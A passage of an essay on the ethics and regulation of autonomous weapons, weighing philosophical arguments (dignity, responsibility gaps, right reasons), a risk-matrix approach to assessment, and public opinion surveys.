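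Heyns cautions that soldiers' conduct is a low standard, because the people who judge soldiers are mostly their peers and tend to sympathise with them. He also cautions that if a weapon harms no civilians in an area where there are none, the credit belongs to the person who chose the area. The result is weak evidence that the machine can tell a civilian from a soldier.

Counting violations also leaves out the times when soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. A robot that never broke the law but always used as much force as the law allowed might kill more people than soldiers do. These objections make Arkin's second premise harder to satisfy than it looks, though they don't refute his argument in principle.

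### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed a "principle of unnecessary risk" in defence of remotely piloted drones. Under this principle, commanders who order someone to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk if a safer means would do as well, provided the safer means neither violates justice nor makes the world worse. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, extends the argument to autonomous weapons. The second premise would be that these weapons can sometimes achieve the goal with less risk to soldiers, and the conclusion is that commanders should then use them.

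However, the drones Strawser discusses already keep the pilot out of danger, and a person still chooses the target. His principle therefore supports autonomy only if remote control would fail or would itself put people at risk. It would support autonomy for a ship's crew under missile attack, but not for a patrol that could use a remotely piloted drone.

Strawser's principle has exceptions. The duty to protect soldiers does not apply if it is unjust to let a machine choose whom to kill, so the principle alone is not enough to refute the objection that doing so is always wrong. It also does not justify the use of autonomous weapons by the side fighting an unjust war. Asaro warns that cheap, bloodless deployments could make the world worse by making it easier for governments to go to war.

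### Human dignity and the authority to kill

Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Two more developed arguments stand behind this slogan, and they lead to different results for older weapons. Asaro's concerns the authority to kill:

1. Killing is legitimate only if a responsible person has considered whether force is legally and morally justified in that case.
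2. A commander may pass this duty on only to another responsible human being, and must then supervise them.
3. A machine is not a responsible human being.
4. Therefore nobody may let a machine initiate lethal force by itself, however few errors it makes.

Heyns supports the first premise with a comparison to courts. Due process includes a right to question how a rule applies to one's own case, which requires someone who can understand the question. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, in which a legislature decides in advance that everyone in some category must die and no judge may consider the individual. People who program or activate an autonomous weapon also decide before they know the circumstances.

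The comparison with due process has limits, because nobody gets a trial before being attacked in war. The law lets armies attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, whatever each of them has done. Asaro can plausibly demand only that somebody has thought about the particular attack, which is much less than due process.

Heyns's own argument starts from the person who is killed:

1. People whom the law allows soldiers to kill still have a right to dignity.
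2. Dignity requires others to treat each person as an irreplaceable individual, not as an object to clear away.
3. An autonomous weapon treats its target as such an object and removes any hope that someone on the other side will show mercy.
4. Therefore its use wrongs even a lawful target.

A gun crew that fires at map coordinates twenty kilometres away never sees the people there, and those people have no way to surrender to the crew. If dignity requires a real chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity, most shelling and bombing violates it. Heyns concedes that targets in modern war often have no such chance, but answers that the hope has not yet disappeared completely. That is a small difference on which to base a prohibition, and it suggests that autonomous weapons are somewhat worse than artillery in this respect, not that they belong in a different moral class.

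Asaro's argument handles the comparison better. The officer who ordered the shelling considered that trench on that day, while nobody considered the person who later steps on a mine. His argument therefore rules out anti-personnel mines, and he seems willing to accept this, since he lists mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. This is a small drawback because many states have already banned them.

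It is harder to say how specific the human decision has to be. Asaro requires one for "each and every use of force". Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily for every release of force. An officer who shells a trench considers the trench, not each soldier in it, and seems to consider about as much when sending a loitering munition there for ten minutes. Heyns similarly thinks there could be meaningful human control over a weapon that enters a building, finds the one enemy commander whom a person has chosen as the target, and strikes soon after launch. So even a categorical argument requires judgements of degree about how large an area and how long a period one human decision can cover.

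Heyns argues that the dignity objection holds even if the machine would save many civilians, because human rights forbid torture even when it would save lives. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down. Neither comparison fits well. The law of war forbids torture but allows soldiers to kill the enemy fighter by other means, and the airline passengers had done nothing to become targets. The civilians whom a less accurate attack would kill also have dignity. Heyns's argument gives dignity some weight, but it does not establish that dignity outweighs any number of civilian lives. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names other critics who think campaigners rely too much on dignity.

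Skerker and colleagues suggest a different basis for the same intuition. In their view, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only in favour of opponents who can understand the value of a life. A machine cannot, so a commander cannot transfer the privilege of killing to it. This would explain why a soldier who accepts the risk of enemy fire may still resent being hunted by a robot. They mainly aim to explain why people find these weapons repugnant, and they take no position on whether this objection outweighs better results. Their model covers volunteers but leaves conscripts to a further argument, which is a serious gap for wars that conscripts fight.

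MacIntosh (2017) rejects the premise that the three arguments share. Armies already deputise people they do not directly control, some of whom are neither obedient nor morally discerning, and he considers deploying a robot not much different. The obvious objection is that a soldier, unlike a robot, can stand trial.

### Who is responsible for the deaths

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He asks whom a court should try.

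1. To fight justly, an army must ensure that people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not fairly responsible for a choice that he or she did not control.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
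5. Therefore it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that a commander who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and remains responsible for them. He says the same of commanders who use existing autonomous weapons, but expects a gap in responsibility to arise as machines start to choose targets in a stronger sense. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them.

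*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that this middle category is incoherent, since something that makes genuine decisions would also be responsible for them. Child soldiers are a fair counterexample. Still, the criticism is persuasive for weapons that only match sensor readings to a profile, because people made all the decisions that anyone could be blamed for. Sparrow's later *Robots and Respect* notes that "autonomy" can mean anything from performing a significant operation without direct oversight to having free will.

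But courts may have trouble finding these people. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the official who reviewed the weapon can each point to their limited role and the system's unpredictability. A conviction for a war crime also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which prosecutors may be unable to prove against any of them.

Some philosophers propose to close the responsibility gap by having someone of high rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Suppose a general signs such a declaration before the aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers. It would then be fair to remove the general from command, and the state could compensate the families. But the signature does not show that the general intended or foresaw the bombing, so it does not establish criminal guilt. Sparrow also says that grieving relatives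 should learn who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The general can explain why he or she launched the aircraft, but has no reasons to give for killing these soldiers.

Accepting responsibility in advance therefore settles who can be made to pay compensation or be dismissed, but it does not establish criminal guilt or explain what happened. It would be more useful if the signatory also saw the test results, could restrict or refuse the mission, and had records that investigators could use to reconstruct an attack. Someone with those powers already has a good deal of control, and could be reckless in using it.

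Other replies look for responsibility elsewhere. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points to legal doctrines for people who direct others to do wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers punishing the machine. Sparrow had anticipated this and argued that a machine we could really punish would have to suffer in a way that deserved our sympathy. He argued that losing it in battle would then be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) draw on just war theory to defend some uses of these weapons and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

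Scholars disagree about how far the objection depends on a weapon's performance. Two of Skerker's co-authors argued earlier that it loses its force if the weapon never makes a mistake. Sparrow requires someone to be responsible for lawful killings too, but a commander can usually answer for those because the commander wanted enemy soldiers killed. Sparrow also accepts that armies cannot avoid every accident, and condemns only weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. So the objection weakens as a weapon becomes more predictable and its attacks easier to investigate, and an assessor can test both.

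### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 Strawser, who had defended drones, joined Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in an argument against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post on their paper, reports their complaint that existing objections tend to depend on the shortcomings of machines. They wanted one that would survive if machines made moral decisions as well as people do:

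1. Those who decide to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. Therefore there is a moral reason against letting them decide whom to kill, even if they choose the same targets as a good soldier.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by the value of a life. Most people would feel uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers, even one that followed the rules. They also argue that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. This claim matters less for machines that learn from examples than for those that follow rules a programmer wrote.

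*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that autonomous weapons are morally preferable even to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons, because a machine without reasons has no bad ones. This argument works if the main concern is to keep hatred and revenge out of war, but less well if the person killed is owed a good reason, because a machine without reasons has no good ones. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound.

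The comparison with artillery reveals a further problem with the argument, which works only if the machine decides rather than its commander. A shell has no reasons, but people don't object to that because the crew had reasons for firing it. Similarly, if a commander has chosen the place, the time and a narrow class of targets, the commander's reasons may cover the whole attack.

The three philosophers accept the odd result that a smart mine, which can tell soldiers from children, would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the smart mine could still be the better weapon, because sparing children may matter more than the objection. Their objection therefore applies however well a machine performs, but good enough performance can outweigh it.

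### The honour of those who use the weapon

The French committee appealed to soldiers' honour when it rejected fully autonomous weapons. The argument is that soldiers keep their moral integrity by deciding, within the law, whom to kill and by living with the decision. A soldier who launches a weapon that picks its own victims still kills, but does not decide whom to kill. On this view, an army that orders soldiers to use such weapons harms them, regardless of what happens to the enemy. Heyns extends the concern to citizens, because the army kills in their name.

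Under an older idea of honour, soldiers may kill only while they risk their own lives. Heyns mentions this view and acknowledges that any unmanned weapon compromises it. Few armed forces could accept this view, because it would rule out remotely piloted drones and much long-range artillery. It also contradicts Strawser's claim that there is a duty to spare one's own soldiers.

The version about deciding does not have this problem, but it gives great weight to the soldier's conscience. Suppose an officer knows that a machine is better at telling civilians from fighters but insists on choosing targets personally. The officer then mistakes a family for fighters and kills them, when the machine would have spared them. The officer's integrity is a poor justification for their deaths. Honour is a reasonable basis for choosing between two weapons that do about equal harm, but it should not outweigh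 a large difference in civilian casualties.

*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, makes the related argument that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse until moral restraint erodes. If so, we would expect commanders to approve wider target profiles, larger areas and longer missions as they get used to the weapon. Armed forces could test this against their own mission records, but not through a trial before the weapon enters service.

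### What a good test result can change

Arkin's and Strawser's arguments depend entirely on what the weapon can do, and the responsibility gap depends largely on how predictable the weapon is. Asaro's and Heyns's arguments, the right-reasons argument, and the claim that soldiers should decide for themselves would apply even to a perfect machine, but other considerations can still outweigh these objections.

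If Asaro is right, no test score can make it acceptable to let a machine decide to kill. To judge acceptability, the assessor then only has to establish which weapons fall under the ban, by checking whether a weapon will attack people and how closely a human decision is tied to each attack.

The inventors of the right-reasons argument believe it is sound but can be outweighed. If they are right, an autonomous weapon has to do better than people by some margin, which the inventors do not specify.

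If all the categorical arguments fail, acceptability comes in degrees and changes with the evidence. A weapon might become acceptable after better trials, and unacceptable again after a software update or a move from the desert to a city. Good enough results could even make using it obligatory. Heyns says commanders may have a duty to use technology that improves targeting, provided it stays under meaningful human control.

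He also gives a reason to ban some weapons that would pass a case-by-case assessment. An army might be able to use an anti-personnel mine lawfully in one place, but the risk that others will misuse mines is high enough to justify a general ban. The same could be true of autonomous weapons, but judging this requires evidence about armies and markets that an assessor looking at a single weapon would not normally collect.

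Before testing starts, a ministry should therefore say which of these positions it holds. Otherwise the programme team can wait for the results and choose the moral theory that suits them.

### Seven questions about two weapons

The arguments are more useful when posed as questions about a specific weapon. One example is a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles while its crew watches. A contrasting example is a drone that searches a town for two hours without a radio link and attacks anyone its software classifies as an armed fighter.

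| Question for the assessor | Missile-defence gun | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|
| Does it harm fewer protected people than the best human team with the same software? | Probably, since people react too slowly to a salvo | Unproven; it must tell fighters from hunters, police officers and people surrendering |
| Does autonomy protect soldiers better than remote control would? | Yes, the crew may have only seconds | Only if jamming makes remote control impossible |
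| Has a responsible person considered this attack, at this place and time? | The crew has considered the threat, and no one is in the missile | No, the user considered only a type of person, up to two hours earlier |
| Does the weapon treat a human being as an object that fits a profile? | No, the target is an object | Yes |
| After a wrongful death, could investigators find out who was to blame and why it happened? | Usually, if the system keeps records | Doubtful, especially if the software is opaque and the drone destroys itself |
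| Whose reasons explain the choice of target? | The crew's, who want to stop the missile | The user's reasons cover fighters in general, but not this person |
| Could a conscientious officer answer for each attack? | Yes | Only for the decision to launch |

The Phalanx gun does well on these moral questions mainly because its target is a missile. It can also be set to engage fast aircraft, which may have people in them, and it then does worse on the questions about dignity and human consideration. An assessor could therefore ask the navy to restrict the target profile, or to require a person's approval before the gun engages anything that might be crewed.

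Even critics of autonomous weapons consider exceptions for such guns. Asaro names missile defences among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require a person to choose the target, but they would accept a supervisor with a veto for Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, provided armies use them to defend against incoming shells and missiles. They would reject any weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation, including the drone.

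The drone also does badly on the questions that depend on performance, so an assessor can reject it today without deciding whether dignity would rule it out however well it performed. The ICRC takes a similar approach in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The philosophical disagreement matters more for the supervised gun that guards a fenced strip of front line for one hour, where civilians are safe and the commander is easy to identify. The decision to cover that strip for that hour might count as deliberation about the attack under Heyns's looser standard, but not under Asaro's, because nobody decides about each use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require more than a veto. They want a person to approve every attack on human beings, even in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present, so that someone can check whether the target is wounded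 or surrendering.

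## A risk matrix for autonomous weapons and ways of finding out what people will tolerate

Unless a ministry refuses every weapon that chooses its own targets, it has to decide how much risk to accept. The French guideline has no scale for this, but Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose one in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, because climate risks, like those of autonomous weapons, have many interacting causes and depend heavily on the place and people affected.

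Experts first estimate the risk that a particular weapon poses in a particular setting. A community then decides how much of that risk to tolerate. This decision is close to the French committee's question about acceptability, although a community can tolerate something that is morally wrong.

### Four determinants of a risk

Blanchard and colleagues build up each risk from four determinants:

- Hazard is whatever could cause the harm. It depends on how much autonomy the weapon has in its critical functions, whether it learns, how well it recognises targets, how far and how long it flies, and what it carries.
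- Exposure covers everyone and everything within the weapon's reach, including civilians, soldiers on both sides, bridges, power plants, groundwater and data systems.
- Vulnerability is what makes these people and things easy to harm. Some civilians cannot afford to leave or depend on medical devices. Soldiers may have had too little training with the weapon, or rely on it too much.
- Response is whatever reduces the risk, such as a geofence (a boundary in the software that the weapon may not cross), a time limit, remote shutdown, outside audits or clear liability rules.

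The components of these determinants are called drivers, and they can interact in three ways. Independent drivers may add up, as a bigger warhead and a weak geofence do. One driver may make another worse. For example, poor target recognition is more dangerous in a weapon that flies for hours without a radio link. Or one driver may set off others in a chain, as when a single malfunction leads to several unintended attacks.

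The assessor also has to consider risks from outside the weapon. Politicians may press for deployment before testing is complete, allies on a joint mission may follow different rules, and a supply shortage may delay a safety component. Strict regulation could also deprive an army of a weapon that would have spared civilians.

Human control comes up under three of the four determinants: autonomy is a hazard, over-reliance a vulnerability and remote shutdown a response. This improves on the French suggestion of rating each function's impact and supervision together, because an inattentive supervisor no longer counts simply as supervision. The paper is less convincing when it also lists legal and ethical principles among the things exposed to harm. The community applies the same principles when deciding what to tolerate, so an assessor could easily count one harm twice.

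### Severity and likelihood

The assessor then condenses all this into two ratings, one for the severity of the harm and one for its likelihood, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Blanchard and colleagues say that all four determinants generally affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. The two ratings together give one of four levels of risk:

| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
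|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

These thresholds are preliminary. Some look too generous, since few people would describe a one-in-six chance of serious harm as negligible.

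The matrix also lacks a unit of time or use. Suppose a weapon has a 10 per cent chance of causing major harm on each mission. The risk of one mission is low, but over twenty missions the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, and the risk is extreme. An assessor must therefore first decide whether the likelihood refers to an attack, a mission or a whole campaign. Otherwise a programme team can get a better rating by choosing a smaller unit.

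### A radar-hunting munition in two places

This example assesses a loitering munition that circles for up to two hours, searches for signals that match its library of enemy radars, and dives at the source without anyone approving the attack. The harm to assess is that it strikes something other than an enemy radar during one mission. All the ratings are illustrative and do not come from tests of a real weapon.

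| Situation (illustrative ratings) | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty area | 0.25 | Minimal | Negligible |
| Empty area, very poor signal library | 0.95 | Minimal | Negligible |
| Beside a town | 0.25 | Major | High |
| Beside a town whose airport radar resembles the enemy's | 0.65 | Major | Extreme |
| Beside a town, with an operator who can see the target and abort | 0.10 | Major | Low |
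| The same, but with weak evidence that the operator would abort in time | 0.10, treated as 0.2–0.4 | Major | High |

The weapon, its software and its crew are the same in the town as in the empty area, so hazard and response do not change. Exposure increases because homes and perhaps a hospital are now within reach, and vulnerability increases because patients cannot run for shelter. Together, these increases raise the severity from minimal to major and the risk from negligible to high.

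A new location can also affect likelihood. At the airport, more civilian transmitters mean more chances of confusion, even though nobody has altered the munition. An assessor who reused the error rate from desert trials would miss this.

The second event to assess is that the munition hits the right radar but also kills people in the flats next door. A smaller warhead or a minimum distance from buildings would reduce this risk, but a better signal library would not. Near the town, this could be the greater danger, and a table that covered only wrong targets would leave it out.

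A ministry should therefore approve the munition only for a particular type of place. If it wants to use the munition near towns, the table suggests spending money on the operator's link and on evidence that the operator can stop an attack in practice.

### How predictability affects the rating

The ICRC has recommended ruling out weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. They also argue against judging a weapon by its predictability alone, since a highly unpredictable weapon or component might be acceptable under some conditions if it can do very little harm.

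Unpredictability is a hazard in their scheme. A weapon that learns from its surroundings may perform better, but it also becomes harder to predict. Unpredictability also makes the risk estimate less reliable, because a team that does not understand a weapon cannot know how often it will fail. The scheme's term for the information behind an estimate is "background knowledge". An assessor would judge its strength by the data from simulations, trials and real use, the soundness of the assumptions, and how far experts agree.

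They then adopt the risk analyst Terje Aven's rule of adjusting a likelihood according to whether the knowledge behind it is strong, medium or weak. For example, experts may put the likelihood of a wrong target below 0.2 but have little evidence. They may put the likelihood of an adversarial attack, in which an enemy deceives the software with manipulated inputs, between 0.2 and 0.4 and have good evidence. The two risks could then count as equally large.

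This rule is perhaps the most useful part of the scheme for assessing human control, because a ministry will usually know less about how a tired operator behaves than about how a sensor does. But it also gives whoever grades the evidence a lot of power over the result. In the munition example, grading the evidence about the operator as weak is enough to raise the risk from low to high, and Blanchard and colleagues give no exact rule for how much to adjust a likelihood.

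The risk from the very unreliable munition in the empty area is negligible only if the munition cannot leave. The paper points out that hardware and software both limit what a machine can do, but hardware limits are more dependable. If the munition has fuel for 30 kilometres and the nearest village is 100 kilometres away, a software error cannot take it there. A geofence, however, is software and could fail together with the rest of the software.

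### From a risk rating to a tolerance threshold

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a given community decides it will accept. Blanchard and colleagues suggest setting it by weighing the damage to a principle, such as distinction, against the benefit of using the weapon. They use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W_xy = (W_x × I_x) / (W_y × C_y)

Here I_x is how badly the weapon interferes with the principle in the situation at hand, which depends largely on the risk rating. C_y is how important the military benefit is in that situation. W_x and W_y are how much the community values the principle and the benefit in general. The higher the result, the stronger the case for protecting the principle, and the lower the tolerance for the weapon.

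Invented numbers for the munition illustrate this. Let 1 stand for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious, and suppose the community values civilian protection and national defence equally, at 4 each. Destroying the radar is moderately important. In the empty area, the result is (4 × 1) / (4 × 2) = 0.5, which favours using the weapon. Beside the town, it is (4 × 4) / (4 × 2) = 2, which favours protecting civilians. If the radar beside the town guards the whole front and its importance rises to 4, the result is 1, which favours neither side.

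The community would finally place the weapon in one of three classes taken from British safety regulation: broadly acceptable, acceptable under some conditions, or unacceptable. The resulting rules could range from a voluntary code of conduct to a complete ban.

Blanchard and colleagues do not assign numbers themselves, because they see no consensus on them and expect people to find them arbitrary. They want a legitimate forum to set the thresholds by deliberation, and they name armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations among those with a stake. The members would have to agree on which principles count, how much each matters and what the weapon is worth to its users. Blanchard and colleagues admit that it is hard to say who belongs to this community of stakeholders when the weapons cross borders. They also leave open who would appoint the members and what would happen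 if the members disagreed.

Anyone who accepts Asaro's argument about the authority to kill would object to the formula itself, because it assumes that a large enough military benefit can outweigh any principle.

### What people say in surveys

Nobody has convened such a global forum, so the main evidence on tolerance comes from surveys. When pollsters ask plainly about weapons that choose their own targets, more people usually oppose than support them. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans, and 55 per cent were opposed, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed.

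In December 2018, the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons, telling them that these weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike today's drones. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports 61 per cent opposed and 22 per cent in favour. In India, however, 50 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent opposed, while Israelis were split at 41 per cent each. Two years later, an Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found 62 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour across 28 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

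The opponents gave reasons similar to those of the philosophers. Amnesty International (2019) reports that 66 per cent of the opponents in the 2018 poll objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable.

People also seem to prefer remote control. In a 2015 online survey of more than a thousand people from 54 countries, 71 per cent said that, if they had to choose, they would rather their country used remotely operated weapons than fully autonomous ones. This question is more useful than one that only asks whether people approve of autonomous weapons, because it includes a realistic alternative.

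More recent results seem more favourable to autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

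These answers are not enough to conclude that world opinion has changed since 2020. The question described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", so respondents did not have to consider that it might hit someone else. Jungherr and colleagues note the defensive wording and expect an offensive weapon to provoke stronger principled opposition.

The best predictor of approval for the autonomous defence system was the belief that AI benefits society, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74 (standardising puts the predictors on a common scale). The coefficient for principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was only −0.17. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, possibly because they expect enemies to have it too. A high approval rating may therefore reflect attitudes to AI in general more than the weapon itself.

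### How far answers move

Opinion shifts most clearly when pollsters mention an enemy. In August 2018 Brookings, a US research institute, asked 2,000 adult internet users about developing AI for warfare, according to C4ISRNET's *How Americans feel about the robots of war* (2018). Thirty per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against.

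Gallup found nearly the same shift seven years later. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53 per cent supported it and 32 per cent opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that the survey covered 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent.

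One sentence about a rival therefore raised support by about 15 points in both polls, and in Gallup's it turned a minority into a majority. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has run several such studies, said in a lecture that moral qualms "go away" when adversaries have the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That overstates the effect, since almost a third of Gallup's respondents remained opposed.

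Both polls asked about developing weapons, which people distinguish from using them. In a US poll by the think tank ITIF (2026), 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 per cent wanted research without deployment, and 13 per cent opposed even research. A government that cited support for "development" as permission to deploy would misread many of its citizens.

Horowitz tested other kinds of framing in a 2016 experiment. With no added context, 48 per cent of his American respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. He gave other respondents scenarios in which the weapons would protect US troops, or told them whether the weapons were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons appeared more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz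 (2016) concludes that it is too early to say that public opposition means these weapons violate the "public conscience" in the Martens clause.

In *How not to measure the public conscience*, Carpenter (2016) objects that Horowitz presented possible advantages as facts and left out malfunctions, civilian deaths and the danger of more wars. She compares his method to asking people about torture after telling them that it works and that a bomb is ticking. Horowitz answers that he already knew from her survey that most people were opposed, and wanted to see whether that opposition would survive favourable assumptions. He adds that a plain question is not neutral either, because someone who dislikes all weapons will also reject autonomous ones.

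His experiment shows that much of the opposition is conditional, but not what people would accept after hearing the arguments on both sides, which must be known to set a tolerance threshold.

A later experiment included one of the missing disadvantages, the risk of hitting the wrong target. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying what they told respondents about this risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The effect of the risk information is somewhat reassuring, because the risk to bystanders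 ought to affect people's answers.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's views depends on moral conviction and on whether they care about the nature of the weapons or about their results. An assessor could ask people about both directly, to find out who might be persuaded by good trials of the radar-hunting munition and who would not be persuaded by any trial.

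### Soldiers and expert panels

There is less evidence about the people who would have to use the weapons. Carpenter reports that most of the military personnel in her 2013 survey also opposed them. In a study at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, both military and civilian staff rated an autonomous weapon as better able to think and plan than a drone with a human operator. If users overestimate what the machine understands, they may supervise it less. Experiments with officers have begun to distinguish tactical from strategic decisions, and human from machine oversight, which general polls rarely do.

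Deliberation panels explore people's views in more depth than polls but involve far fewer people. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2023) convened two panels of experts from military operations, foreign policy, non-governmental organisations and industry. They gave the panels a scenario in which soldiers clear roadside bombs while an autonomous aircraft protects them from above. The aircraft carries missiles and software that recognises faces, people and weapons.

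Participants ranked several ways of using the aircraft by how acceptable they were, discussed the values behind their choices, and then ranked the options again. In one option, the aircraft identifies three people behind a rock as enemy fighters aiming at the soldiers, with 99 per cent confidence, and asks the commander for permission to attack. In another, it attacks automatically. Participants could also say that no option was acceptable.

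Participants found it most acceptable to use the aircraft only for early warning. After the discussion, the automatic attack swapped places with another option in the ranking. Participants' technical or operational experience also affected their rankings, so a ministry could influence the result by choosing whom to invite. The method requires balanced arguments, a diverse group and an independent facilitator. It helps to resolve the dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz because participants hear more than one side before they give their final answer.

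These panels were too small and specialised to set a national threshold, let alone a global one, but they suggest which values a larger forum would have to discuss. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability. The paper found no published study that establishes how much weight each should have, so anyone who uses Alexy's formula still has to invent the weights.

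### Objections to rating and polling

One mathematical objection is that words such as "light" and "serious" rank harms without showing how far apart they are, so multiplying them can give arbitrary results. Suppose two weapons bring the same military benefit. The first interferes to a high degree with a principle of low value, and the second to a medium degree with a principle of medium value. If low, medium and high stand for 1, 2 and 3, the products are 3 and 4, and the second weapon is worse. If they stand for 2, 4 and 16, which Blanchard and colleagues mention among the possible values, the products are 32 and 16, and the first weapon is worse.

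The matrix avoids multiplication because its designers fill in each cell directly, but its boundaries cause a similar problem. If the likelihood of a major harm rises from 0.19 to 0.21, the risk rating jumps from low to high. Blanchard and colleagues mention continuous scales with bands of uncertainty as an alternative, and point out that people can weigh principles against each other without numbers.

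Another answer is to trust only results that hold when the numbers change. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations and one imaginary, well-governed system on five aspects of human control, using their own weights. The imaginary system ranked first whatever the weights, because its lowest score was 0.85 and the highest score of any real operation was 0.70. But it passed their threshold only narrowly, and would fail if each of its scores were 0.035 lower. The best real operation would need 0.215 more on each score to pass. Rough ratings were therefore a much safer basis for rejecting the real operations than for approving the imaginary system.

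Rare disasters are harder to deal with because nobody knows how often they happen. If a munition completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An army that launched a thousand of them might see ten failures, even if the trials resembled the war. Aven's adjustment for weak knowledge helps a little by preventing a team from treating ignorance as safety. It may be more effective to limit the damage a failure can do by using a smaller warhead, less fuel or fewer launches at a time, because engineers can check those limits even when they cannot estimate how likely a failure is.

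The people most at risk are also missing from most of this research. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in Ukraine or any other active war zone, and Verdiesen and Dignum consulted experts. Such surveys may miss harms that people have suffered while living under drones. Blanchard and colleagues cite reports that, under the constant threat, children stopped going to school and women had more miscarriages. A ministry could invite refugees and others with this experience onto its panels, even though an army can hardly poll a town before striking a radar next to it. Humanitarian law protects the townspeople whether or not anyone has consulted them, but in the proposed scheme the forum decides how much that protection weighs against military benefit, so it matters who takes part.

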